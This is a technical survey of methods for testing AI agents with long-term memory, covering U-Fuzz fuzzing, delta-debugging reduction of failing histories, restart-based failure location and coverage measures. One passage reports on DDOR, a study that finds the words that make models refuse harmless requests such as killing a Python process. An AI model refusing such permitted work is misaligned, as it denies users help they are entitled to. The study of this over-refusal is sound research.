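At the start of each round, U-Fuzz lists its obligations. An obligation combines a seed, a type of change and a specific target, such as "delete Ana's seat preference from this checkpoint". The list is finite, even though there are endless ways to phrase a question. U-Fuzz tries every obligation before it generates extra variants, and drops an obligation after a fixed number of failed attempts to produce a valid test.

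U-Fuzz checks that a test is valid before running it. A language model may help with the wording, but it can't choose the target or approve the result. For questions, a program extracts the person, attribute and time period again and compares them with the plan. For memory changes, the program inspects the record before and after the change, or reads the log of the operation. U-Fuzz never asks the agent whether it remembers the fact, because that is the behaviour under test.

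The original test and the changed one then run on separate copies of the checkpoint. U-Fuzz keeps a changed test for the next round if it retrieves a note that no earlier test in the round has retrieved, or if the ordered list of results is new. Among the tests it keeps, it sets priorities with the score

$$s = \frac{c + n + d}{3} \text{ for reworded questions,} \qquad s = \frac{c + n}{2} \text{ for other changes.}$$

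Here $c$ is the share of retrieved notes that are new in this round, and $n$ is 1 if the ordered list is new and 0 otherwise. The term $d$ measures how much the ranking changed after the rewording, with more weight on the top results. If two of ten retrieved notes are new and the list is new, an update scores $(0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6$. The score does not depend on whether a test failed.

Here the ordered list of results serves as an abstract state, and the record of earlier lists serves as a seen set. This abstraction is rather sensitive, since even swapping the ninth and tenth notes produces a new state. But a poor abstraction does less harm in fuzzing than in model checking, because fuzzing results aren't treated as proof. It may waste some runs or drop a useful test.

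### What U-Fuzz found

The main experiment tested four memory systems with two benchmarks of long conversations. Every method had 8,000 valid executions on LoCoMo and 4,000 on LongMemEval-S. The table gives the number of unique failures on LoCoMo, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Mem0 | A-MEM | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| A language model writes and selects the tests | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
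| A language model predicts which tests will fail | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Guided only by newly reached notes | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz, questions only | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| U-Fuzz, both | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

On Mem0, U-Fuzz found one unique failure per 177 executions, compared with one per 630 for random changes. On LongMemEval-S, it also found the most failures for every system, between 40.3 and 66.3.

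On Graphiti, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures as the method guided only by newly reached notes, though the two retrieved similar shares of the stored notes at least once (46% and 47%). The number of notes reached therefore doesn't explain the difference. A note that supports a correct answer to one question can still drop out of the results when the wording changes or another note arrives.

Question changes found failures faster at first because they could reuse an existing checkpoint, but they stopped finding new failures sooner. Memory changes started slowly but kept finding failures that question changes couldn't reach. They were especially productive on Graphiti, where updates and deletions can alter the graph's structure and therefore later searches.

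The researchers also removed parts of U-Fuzz one at a time. Removing any of the six types of change reduced the number of failures found. Among the question changes, asking about another stored fact contributed most. Updates and deletions mattered more on Graphiti than on Mem0, and unrelated changes had a smaller effect. Of the feedback signals, newly reached notes widened the search the most, while new result lists and changed rankings helped find further failures among notes the search had already reached.

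A final experiment hid the retrieved notes, as many commercial services do. U-Fuzz had access only to the answers, and kept a test if its answer's embedding was unlike those of earlier answers. It ran 2,000 executions each on Mem0 and Graphiti, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language models, and still found more failures than random changes or an unguided language model did. But a tester can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the agent retrieved the wrong note or misread the right one.

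After an update, U-Fuzz reports a failure whenever the old note ranks above the new one, even if the model compares the dates and answers correctly. Users may never notice some of these failures, particularly in systems that keep old facts on purpose. U-Fuzz also runs each pair of tests only once, so some failures may be random rather than caused by the change.

U-Fuzz looks for cases where an agent misuses correct memory, so it discards tests in which the memory change went wrong. If a customer has said "aisle" twice and a forget request removes only one record, the validity check rejects the test because the other record remains. A tester would need separate deletion tests to find that bug.

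The opposite problem is a memory state that no real history produces, because a failure in that state could be a false alarm. U-Fuzz uses a memory system's own update and delete functions where they exist, but a customer's message may change more than a direct call does. For example, directly editing one A-MEM note might leave the descriptions of neighbouring notes out of date. In one published example, U-Fuzz avoids this by supplying a later message in which a user who played tennis every Sunday now plays every other Sunday. The memory system then builds the new state itself. If a failure follows a direct edit, the tester can check it by looking for an ordinary conversation that starts from an empty memory and leads to the same wrong answer.

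## Reducing a failing history to a short one

When a random generator finds the seat bug, the failing history may contain 50 messages, although four are enough to trigger the bug. Shrinking is an automatic search for those four. A program removes part of the history, runs what is left, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails.

### Delta debugging on eight operations

The standard algorithm is ddmin, short for minimizing delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) published in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. It needs a test with three possible outcomes. A candidate can fail in the way under investigation, pass, or stay unresolved, for instance because the input makes no sense. The algorithm then works like this:

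1. Split the history into $n$ parts of about equal size, starting with $n = 2$.
2. Test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and start again with $n = 2$.
3. Otherwise, test the history with one part left out, for each part in turn. If a candidate fails, keep it and lower $n$ by one (but not below two), so that the parts stay the same size.
4. If nothing has failed, double $n$ and repeat. Stop when every part is a single operation.

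Suppose the faulty store from the first section fails on this history:

1. Ana says "aisle".
2. Ana says "window".
3. Ben says "window".
4. Ben books a flight.
5. Ana books a flight.
6. Ben books another flight.
7. Ana asks the assistant to forget her preference.
8. Ana books another flight and gets an aisle seat.

| Step | Operations in each candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts | 1–4; 5–8 | No failure |
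| Four parts | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | No failure |
| One of the four parts left out | 3–8; then 1–2 with 5–8 | The second candidate fails, so 3 and 4 go |
| One of the remaining three parts left out | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Fails, so 5 and 6 go |
| Single operations | 1; 2; 7; 8 | No failure |
| One operation left out | 2, 7, 8; 1, 7, 8; 1, 2, 8; 1, 2, 7 | No failure, so the search stops |

This takes 17 different tests, because the algorithm can reuse earlier results when a candidate comes up again. In the preprint *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller shows that a history of $n$ operations needs at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests, or 88 for eight operations. If a single operation causes the failure by itself, $2 \log_2 n$ tests are enough, or six for eight operations.

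The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single operation makes the failure disappear. For a failing history $c$,

$$\text{test}(c \setminus \{\delta\}) \neq \text{fail} \quad \text{for every operation } \delta \in c.$$

A 1-minimal history need not be the shortest one. Suppose Ana says "aisle", "window" and "window" again, makes two forget requests, and then books. Each forget request deletes the newest record, so the assistant books an aisle seat. If one "window" message is removed, the store ends up empty and the assistant asks which seat she wants. If one forget request is removed, the assistant books a window seat, which is a different failure. No single message can be removed without losing the original failure, yet removing one "window" and one forget request together leaves the familiar four-message history. MacIver (2019), who created Hypothesis, explains that finding the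 smallest failing input would almost always take an exponential search, so practical tools make local changes and stop when none of them helps.

This works well on ordinary software. In one of Zeller's cases, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 recorded user actions, and ddmin cut them to three in 82 test runs. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025), Yang, Ren and colleagues had a language model write ddmin-style reducers for 200 faulty competition programs, whose failing inputs had a median size of 1 MB. Given up to one minute each, 95% of the reducers succeeded, and they shortened the inputs by 89.1% on average.

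### Keeping preconditions true

Four of the 17 candidates in the example break a rule of the seat test, because Ana asks the assistant to forget a preference when she has none. Tools in the QuickCheck family reject such candidates by stepping through each shortened history with the reference model and checking every precondition before they run anything. They also reject a history in which an operation depends on the result of a removed one, such as a cancellation without its booking.

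Hypothesis instead shortens or simplifies the sequence of random choices that produced the history, then reruns the generator on the new choices. The generator applies the preconditions as usual, so this method also produces only valid histories.

Both kinds of tool simplify values as well as removing operations. For instance, Hypothesis could replace "window" with "aisle" in the failing history. If the history still failed, the developer would know that the bug doesn't depend on a change of preference.

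For an agent, the reference model can also greatly reduce the number of runs. This failure requires Ana to make a booking after a valid forget request, and the dictionary shows which candidates contain that sequence. Only four of the 17 do, so the other 13 don't need to be run on the assistant.

### What happens when a message is gone

Shrinking is easiest to interpret when the parts of a history don't affect each other, but in a conversation they often do. If the assistant asked "Aisle or window?" and the customer replied "the second one", the reply means something else, or nothing, once shrinking removes the question. The seat test avoids this problem because every message opens a new session and makes sense by itself.

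The A-MEM memory system may rewrite older notes when it adds a new one, so removing one message can change what the store holds about another. If the failure disappears when ddmin removes an early remark, the remark may have contained a fact necessary for the failure, or it may only have led the model to word a later note differently.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem, removing unnecessary edits made by coding agents. In one example, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing to fix a Linux kernel bug, but only three of those lines were necessary. Whether one edit can be removed may depend on others, so TRIM first tries removing all the edits from one round, then all the edits to one file, then single edits. It needed about half as many validation runs as delta debugging. A shrinker for memory histories could likewise try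 removing whole sessions before single messages, which would keep most replies together with their questions.

Retrieval can cause a message to affect how the assistant handles an unrelated topic. In the earlier example, where a remark about a sister in Lisbon displaced the window note, a shrinker would rightly keep the remark, because the booking is correct without it. But a developer who reads the short history might conclude that the assistant mishandles messages about sisters, when any other note with a similar score would also have displaced the window note.

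Some retrieval failures can't be reduced to a short history. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten notes, and the window note ranks eleventh, behind the old aisle note and nine irrelevant ones. Removing any of the nine would cause the window note to be retrieved, so the reduced history must keep them all. Zeller had a comparable case with FLEX, a program that crashed on runs of 2,121 or more characters, so the minimized input was still 2,121 characters long.

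### Staying with the same failure

A shorter history can also fail for a different reason. Suppose the test only checks whether the assistant booked a seat when it should have asked. If the language model sometimes guesses "aisle" for new customers, ddmin may reduce the history to a single booking request. That request exposes a real bug, but the developer may never see the deletion bug that caused the original failure.

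Zeller measured this effect on crashes. When any crash counted as a failure, ddmin reduced a 10,000-character input for the typesetting program TROFF to 3 characters. When the crash also had to occur at the same place in the code, reached through the same calls, 393 characters remained. *SEDCoT* (2026), which describes a system for translating COBOL programs, raises the same concern about tests that only distinguish pass from fail. The system therefore first tries to repair the code using the full failing input, and shrinks the input only in the last round.

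Agents rarely crash, so a tester needs another way to identify the failure. For the seat bug, the test could check that the wrong booking followed a forget request and that the model's input contained the record from Ana's first message. But Zeller points out that comparing more details always makes the minimized input larger. If the test required the same wording in every reply, the shrinker could remove almost nothing.

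### When the failure comes and goes

Delta debugging also assumes that a candidate gives the same result every time. Suppose the original history fails in 30% of runs. The tester runs each candidate ten times and accepts it if at least one run fails. If a candidate is a valid reduction and still fails 30% of the time, the chance that all ten runs pass is

$$0.7^{10} = 0.028,$$

so the shrinker wrongly rejects it 2.8% of the time. That sounds acceptable, but over 40 such decisions the chance of at least one mistake is

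$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^{40} \approx 0.68.$$

Wrongly rejecting a candidate leaves unnecessary messages in the history, which is a nuisance but not misleading in itself. More runs per candidate quickly reduce this risk. With 19 runs each, the chance of any wrong rejection over the 40 decisions falls to about 4.5%.

This rule requires only one failure, so the tester can stop as soon as one occurs. A valid reduction then takes 3.3 runs on average, while a candidate that never fails takes all 19. In the worst case, a history of 50 messages could still need 2,650 tests, or about 50,000 runs of the agent.

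Accepting a candidate after a single failure has its own risk. If the shortened history fails only 5% of the time, at least one of ten runs will fail with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40.$$

The shrinker can easily replace a history that fails often with one that fails rarely. After that, ten runs of a valid reduction will show no failure 60% of the time, and the search is likely to get stuck. To prevent this, the tester can first measure how often the original history fails, then use Wald's sequential test to check that each candidate fails at close to that rate.

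The final history needs fresh runs because the shrinker selected it for having failed. The tester can also remove the remaining messages again, one at a time, and run each shortened history many times. For a history of four messages, running each shortened version 59 times would take 236 runs. If none failed, the upper bound on each version's failure rate would be just below 5%. This check is as close as a tester can get to 1-minimality when the results are random.

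### Messages, records or model input

A tester can avoid most of these runs by shrinking something smaller than the conversation. The figures in the table are for an assumed history of 50 messages, with three model calls per message and 19 runs per candidate.

| What the tester shrinks | What happens in each run | Model calls per candidate | What a short failing result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | The agent goes through the shortened conversation from an empty memory | Up to 2,850 | A customer can cause the failure with these messages |
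| The stored records | The tester restores the store from just before the last message, removes some records and sends that message | 57 | These records are enough to cause the wrong behaviour |
| The input to the final model call | The tester removes text from the recorded input and calls the model once | 19 | The model responds wrongly to this text |

Snapshots can reduce the replaying needed to shrink a message history, since a candidate that leaves out only message 40 can start from the state saved after message 39.

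The two methods that need less computation can miss the fault. In the seat example, the store before the last booking contains one record, "aisle", and an assistant that finds this record is right to book an aisle seat. Shrinking the records or the input shows which record led to the booking, but the fault is in the earlier deletion, which neither method runs again. Editing the store may also leave it in a state that no conversation could produce.

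Removing records can also change which answer is correct. If the shrinker removes the window note in the Lisbon example, the assistant still books an aisle seat and the test still reports a failure, even though "aisle" is now the right answer. The search then ends with a store in which nothing is wrong. When the tester shrinks messages, the reference model recomputes the correct answer for each candidate. When shrinking records or model input, the tester has to recompute it separately or protect the notes that make the assistant's answer wrong.

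The methods can be combined. Shrinking the model's input takes little compute and might show that the assistant relied on the aisle note. The tester can then find the session that note came from and start shrinking the messages from a history with only that session, any later ones about seats, and the final booking. If this shorter history doesn't fail, the tester can return to the full one.

### Published uses on language models

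There doesn't appear to be a published tool that shrinks the histories of agents whose memory spans several sessions. The nearest work shrinks single prompts and instructions.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used ddmin to shorten the examples in a prompt that turns programming requests into logical formulas. They tested six models at two temperatures. Each candidate gets one of three verdicts:

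- "Preserved" means that the output matches the original formulas, and does so again on a second run.
- "Lost" means that the output no longer contains the expected formulas.
- "Unresolved" covers formulas that differ from the original ones and matches that the second run doesn't reproduce.

The algorithm keeps a reduction only if the verdict is "preserved". It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% to 87.3%. Treating unstable results as unresolved keeps the algorithm from cutting too much, but Alfageeh and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave the prompt longer than necessary.

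But two matching runs are weak evidence of stability. In ten fresh runs with the shortened prompts at temperature zero, only four of the six models gave the right output every time. At the higher temperature, only three did. The rule would also work badly for rare failures. If a history fails in 30% of runs, both runs will fail only 9% of the time, so the shrinker would reject 91% of valid reductions.

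Each shortened prompt was also run on the other five models. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%, and the prompt shortened for one model worked on none of the others. A shortened history may be just as specific to one model, so a tester should keep the original history for use after a model upgrade.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. It removes sentences first, then words, and uses a small language model to judge whether each response is a refusal. For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the remaining fragment is "kill". Finding a fragment takes only about 14 model calls per prompt, because the prompts are short and each candidate is queried once, at temperature zero. Server load can change answers even at temperature zero,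 so a single query may be misleading when the model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a fragment of a prompt may trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt did. They tested this indirectly by rewording only the fragment. This removed 86% of the refusals on a set of short prompts but only 52% on a set with longer ones, so for many of the longer prompts, the fragment was enough to cause a refusal but was not the only cause.

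*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions of skills, which are packages of instructions that a coding agent loads when needed. The agent reads these descriptions to choose a skill for each request. Trying every candidate description in the real agent would be slow, so ddmin tests them in a simulation where a language model must pick the right skill from a list of six. Each simulated choice takes about two seconds.

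They then checked the shortened descriptions in a real agent, Claude Code. Of 600 skills, 252 (42.0%) still loaded when they should, and another 245 (40.8%) loaded only after the program put back some of the deleted text. For 39 more, the program restored the original description, and the remaining 64 didn't load even with the original. The simulation had therefore removed too much text for more than half of the skills whose original description worked. A tester who shortens a history using a cheaper language model or a simplified memory store should expect similar errors, so any shortened history that fails in that setup must also be shown to fail in the real agent.

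### Restarting instead of removing

Shrinking produces a short history but doesn't show at which step the agent went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an October 2026 paper, keep the history as it is and restart the agent from different points in it. The value of a history $h_t$ after $t$ steps is the probability that the agent still succeeds from there:

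$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t).$$

If $V$ falls sharply from one step to the next, the agent lost the task at that step. Each restart begins from a point the agent actually reached, so there are no invalid histories to filter out.

The experiment tested two coding agents on 150 tasks. Intermediate states were rebuilt by repeating the recorded commands in a new container, and a run was dropped if any output differed. Each remaining run was continued eight times from each of a series of points. More points were then added where $V$ seemed to fall, along with up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

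The usual way to locate a failure is to have a person or a language model read the record and mark the first mistake. Four language models produced 162 such labels for 47 failed runs of the main agent. For 107 of the labels (66%), the chance of success didn't drop at the marked step. Measured drops typically came about 28% of the way through a run, often while the agent was only reading files. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none. The labeling models tended to mark later edits, where the wrong idea became visible, or early steps that looked like mistakes but didn't lower the chance of success.

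The exact step is hard to identify even with this many continuations. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps with no dominant drop. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. They could more reliably find a point after which the chance of success stayed below 15%. Both agents used models from the same family, and the judges all came from one company, so other combinations might give different percentages.

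Restarts would work well for the travel assistant with the memory system that merges two statements correctly in nine runs out of ten. Suppose a customer says "aisle" twice, asks the assistant to forget it, and then books. After the first message, 90% of continuations end correctly, but none do once the system has stored the second "aisle" as a separate record. The drop shows which write was faulty, whereas shrinking would return all four messages.

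The store that never merges records, by contrast, fails on this history every time, so $V$ is zero from the start and cannot drop. Shen and colleagues had to leave out such tasks, and for the main agent only 21 of the 150 tasks had a success rate in the usable range. Shrinking, however, is well suited to these failures, because it needs the fewest runs when the failure occurs every time.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reruns an agent from the middle of a failed run, but first has a language model guess which step went wrong and rewrite an instruction or plan at that point. The system then continues from there three times. The guess counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction but make no real progress.

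The edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at web and general assistant tasks into successes, and 49% of failed attempts at mathematics problems. On the web and assistant tasks, 15% to 35% of the guesses were validated and 14% to 24% were refuted. Another 29% to 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the new instruction. In one case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool to do that.

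A successful edit gives a developer something that neither shrinking nor prefix values provide, namely a correction that may work. But some of the successes may be luck. If an agent would succeed in 30% of restarts without any edit, at least two out of three would succeed

$$3 \cdot 0.3^2 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

of the time, so about 22% of useless edits would count as validated. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two that add feedback at the end of a run, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed cases. That comparison doesn't show how often the agent would have recovered from the chosen step by itself. Restarting from the same step without the edit, which is how Shen and colleagues estimate $V$, would supply the missing number.

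## Measuring how much of an agent's behaviour the tests cover

Shrinking and restarts help only after a test has failed. When every test passes, either the assistant is correct or the histories were too easy, so the tester needs to know what the tests covered. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what a test suite must exercise. The tester can then report what fraction of the list the suite has exercised, but the meaning of that fraction depends on what the list contains.

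### From states to sequences

The simplest ways to measure coverage of a state machine are to count the states and the transitions that the tests reach. *Tracing Execution of Software for Design Coverage* gives the example of a phone application with five states (idle, editing a message, sending it, dialling and talking) and eight transitions. A test that sends a message and then makes a call enters all five states but takes only five of the eight transitions. It doesn't check what happens when a call comes in while the user is writing a message.

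State coverage can reveal a state that the system can't enter. Transition coverage can also reveal an operation that gives a wrong output in one particular state. A transfer error, where the output is right but the next state is wrong, may show up only after further operations, so the tests need longer sequences. N-switch coverage, a family of criteria that Chow discussed in 1978, requires every sequence of $N+1$ adjacent transitions. Transition coverage is the same as 0-switch coverage, while 1-switch coverage requires every pair of adjacent transitions and 2-switch coverage every triple. According to *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation from Finite State* (2022), N-switch coverage is one of the best-known criteria in industry.

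The travel assistant has three states (never told, held and forgotten) and three operations (tell, forget and ask). If customers may ask it to forget at any time, every operation is possible in every state. With $S$ states and $O$ operations, there are then $S \cdot O^k$ sequences of $k$ transitions. Adding a second, independent preference, such as a meal, gives the assistant nine states and six operations.

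| What the tests must cover | One preference | Two preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 9 | 54 |
| Pairs | 27 | 324 |
| Triples | 81 | 1,944 |

A single history can cover all nine transitions: ask, forget, tell "aisle", tell "window", ask, forget, forget, ask, tell "aisle". The faulty store from the first section passes this test. The first of the two consecutive forget requests leaves the old "aisle" record behind, but the second removes it before the customer asks again. Covering all 27 pairs can miss the bug too, if each pair gets its own short history.

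Covering all 81 triples always finds the fault, because one of them is tell, forget, ask, starting from the held state. To reach that state, the customer must already have stated a preference, so the complete history has two stated preferences, a forget request and a booking. Faults that take more steps to appear would need longer sequences, and no fixed length catches every fault.

Because the agent's behaviour is partly random, each triple has to be tested many times. It takes 59 runs without a failure to put the upper bound on a triple's failure probability just below 5%, so the 81 triples need 4,779 runs and the 1,944 triples need 114,696. A third preference would bring the total to more than 1.1 million. The tester can join many triples into one long history, but their results are then no longer independent.

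### Covering orders instead of paths

Many failures depend on one event happening before another, whatever happens in between. A sequence covering array is a set of tests that together contain every possible order of any $t$ events, though other events may come between them. *Testing Event Sequences*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to a 2012 paper by Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues. For $t = 2$, two tests are enough for any number of events: one order of all the events and its reverse.

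Take four events: the customer says "aisle", says "window", asks the assistant to forget, and books. There are 24 ways to order them, but these six histories contain every order of any three:

1. Aisle, forget, window, book
2. Aisle, book, window, forget
3. Window, forget, aisle, book
4. Window, book, aisle, forget
5. Forget, book, aisle, window
6. Book, forget, window, aisle

The faulty store passes all six. Its bug appears only when both preferences come first, then the forget request, then the booking. Any three of these events appear in the right order in at least one of the six histories, but no history has all four in that order. Another set of six histories that also covers every three-event order does include the failing order, so a three-way array may find this bug by luck. With only four events, guaranteeing that the tests find such a bug requires running all 24 orders.

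In these arrays, each event occurs exactly once. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) also describes versions in which events can repeat and a constraint rules out some orders. Tests of memory need both, because a customer can state the same preference twice but can't cancel a booking before making it. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) uses automata to define which kinds of sequence the tests must include. For the travel assistant, a tester could require "two stated preferences, then a forget request, then a booking, with anything in between". That would target the bug directly, but only a tester who already suspected the bug would specify that sequence.

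### Tools, paths and states in AgentAssay

All these criteria require a known state machine, which most agents don't have. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and suggest measures such as coverage of memory states and tool-use patterns. The tester has to decide what counts as 100% coverage for each measure.

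AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing tool, has five measures of coverage. One is tool coverage, the share of the agent's available tools that the tests call. If the travel assistant can search memory, save a record, delete a record and make a booking, and the tests never trigger a deletion, its tool coverage is 75%. This number is easy to interpret, but a tool counts as covered after a single call.

Path coverage counts distinct sequences of actions and tool calls. Nobody knows how many paths are possible, so AgentAssay can estimate the total with Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If the tests have followed $d$ different paths, $f_1$ of them exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimate is

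$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose the travel assistant has followed 12 paths, six of them once and three of them twice. The estimated total is $12 + 36/6 = 18$, so path coverage is 12/18, or 67%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to $13 + 49/6 \approx 21.2$ and coverage falls to 61%, even though the tests have now exercised one more path. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such drops can happen.

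More seriously, the estimate covers only paths that the same kind of test would eventually produce. If no test includes a forget request, the total leaves out the paths that follow such a request, and the suite can approach 100% without them. Paths also don't record what the memory contains, so an agent can follow the same path whether it books the correct seat or one it was asked to forget.

For states, AgentAssay groups concrete states under abstract labels and counts the labels that the tests have reached. With $m$ labels, the score is

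$$C_{\text{state}} = 1 - e^{-m/\lambda},$$

where the tester sets $\lambda$ to the number of abstract states they expect. A suite that reaches exactly that many scores $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. For the three states of the travel assistant, the choice of $\lambda$ matters more than the tests:

| $\lambda$ | Score after reaching all three states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |

Bhardwaj calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because the tester has to run tests to estimate the constant used in the score. The other two measures count extreme parameter values and the language models tested, and the overall score is the geometric mean of all five. Lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 1 would raise the overall score by about 30% without any new tests. The state score can still be useful for comparing two test suites for the same agent, as long as $\lambda$ and the labels stay fixed.

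### Coverage of stored text

Retrieval seems to offer a more natural denominator, the number of stored items. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, apply this idea to systems that search a fixed collection of documents, which they cut into short pieces called chunks. If $C$ is the set of all chunks and $R_k(q)$ the $k$ chunks that the search returns for query $q$, the coverage of a test suite $T$ is

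$$CC(T) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{q \in T} R_k(q)\right|}{|C|}.$$

A hundred queries that all retrieve the same three chunks from a collection of 100 chunks cover 3% of the collection, however good the answers are.

The experiments used one collection of clinical records and four of financial documents, each containing between 2,160 and 16,940 chunks, and retrieved three chunks per query. Running every query retrieved only 13% to 38% of the chunks, depending on the collection. For the clinical records, a language model had written queries to target chunks that earlier queries had missed, but all 1,709 queries together still retrieved only a quarter of the collection. A low coverage score can therefore mean either that the tests are poor or that hardly any question would retrieve the remaining chunks.

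Kim and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the next query. Always picking the query that adds the most new chunks reached half of the attainable coverage, on average, 1.7 times as fast as random selection. Some advantage was certain because this method selects for the quantity it is scored on, but the result shows how much randomly selected queries repeat each other.

The collections didn't change during these experiments, whereas an agent's memory changes constantly. Suppose a customer says "aisle", then "window", and then books a flight. If the search returns both notes, chunk coverage is 100%, even though the tests haven't included a forget request. After a forget request, a correct assistant should retrieve neither note. If the faulty store returns "aisle", that retrieval still counts towards coverage.

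An update causes a similar problem. A test that retrieves the aisle note before the customer says "window" can't show which note will rank higher afterwards, because a successful retrieval is evidence only about the store at that time.

### Coverage of written instructions

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) takes its coverage denominator from the instructions in agents' skills. A language model turned the instructions into constraints of the form "When X, the agent shall do Y", and people checked and corrected them. One constraint requires an agent that adds calculated values to a spreadsheet to use Excel formulas. Background remarks and author names don't count as constraints. The 202 skills in a public benchmark yielded 4,283 constraints.

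A run covers a constraint if the constraint's condition occurs, whether or not the agent then obeys. The spreadsheet constraint applies when the agent adds a calculated value, so a run without one leaves the constraint uncovered. If the agent calculates the values in Python and pastes in the results, the run covers the constraint but the agent violates it. Recording coverage separately from compliance distinguishes a failed test from a missing one.

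Another language model labelled which constraints each run had covered. On 359 sampled cases, its labels matched human labels 88.6% of the time, and two people's labels matched each other 98.1% of the time. Each of five combinations of agent and model then ran the benchmark's 87 tasks three times.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Constraints covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% |
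| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% |

The benchmark leaves more than half of the instructions untested for every agent. The judge disagrees with people on one case in nine, so the small differences between the rows mean little.

Tan and colleagues also rewrote skills to emphasise instructions that an agent had failed to follow, then had the agent retry the failed tasks. On average, 16.0% of these retries succeeded. Because each retry is compared with a single failed run, some of the successes may be due to chance. Rerunning the tasks with the original skills would show how many.

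For an agent with memory, this criterion can check rules such as "when a customer asks you to forget a preference, delete it". But a test with one stated preference and one request to forget it covers that rule, and the faulty store passes. The rule's condition doesn't include earlier updates, so the coverage report gives the tester no reason to try them.

### What existing test suites reach

Agent developers mostly test the parts that behave like ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% went to the part that uses the language model to plan. Only about 1% of tests involved prompts.

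Even the ordinary code has large gaps in test coverage where it handles model output. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the harness code that depends on model output in ten popular open-source agents. Their analysis program marks every place where the harness receives a reply from a model, then follows the reply through variables, function calls and conditions until it finds no more code that the reply can affect. The code that depends on model output made up 22% of the lines on average, and the existing tests ran only 44% of it.

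The researchers then randomly sampled 700 predicates, the conditions that decide which branch a program takes, from this code. Two annotators independently labelled each predicate's purpose, with almost perfect agreement. A predicate counts as fully covered if the tests exercise all of its outcomes.

| Predicates | Number in sample | Fully covered | Not covered at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 25.6% | 49.9% |
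| Handling of tool calls | 165 | 63 (38%) | 64 (39%) |
| Control of the agent's workflow | 98 | 14 (14%) | 62 (63%) |

Tool calls are easier to test because a schema lists the allowed fields, so a developer can write a valid call and vary it. Workflow predicates are harder because they often depend on earlier events. For example, the travel assistant's harness might hold back a booking while a deletion is pending. To reach both outcomes of that condition, a test needs a stored preference, a forget request, an unfinished deletion and a mocked model reply that proposes a booking. Each part must have the form the rest of the harness expects, or the test stops with an error before reaching the condition.

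Good test utilities clearly improve coverage. One of the ten agents, Kimi Code, has reusable helpers that build valid model replies and simulate whole exchanges, and its tests ran 93% of the lines that depend on model output. Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which prompts a language model to write tests using the rules that connect the parts of the harness. Its tests raised the number of fully covered workflow predicates from 14 to 41.

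Because these tests use mocked replies, full coverage would show that the harness had handled every outcome at least once, but not how often a real model's replies lead to each one.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

Measuring coverage is useful only if test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Xiong and colleagues give the most direct evidence for agents. They created artificial faults by making small changes to the code that depends on model output, and the existing tests detected 34% of them on average. In their figures for the ten agents, branch coverage and the share of faults detected have a correlation of 0.95.

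Much of that correlation is unavoidable, because a test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs. But about 26% of the artificial faults were in code that the tests did run, and the tests still passed. Either the faulty value never affected anything that a test checked, or the checks were too weak. A memory test can have the same weakness if it accepts the agent's reply "I've forgotten that" without making a booking to check whether the agent still uses the information.

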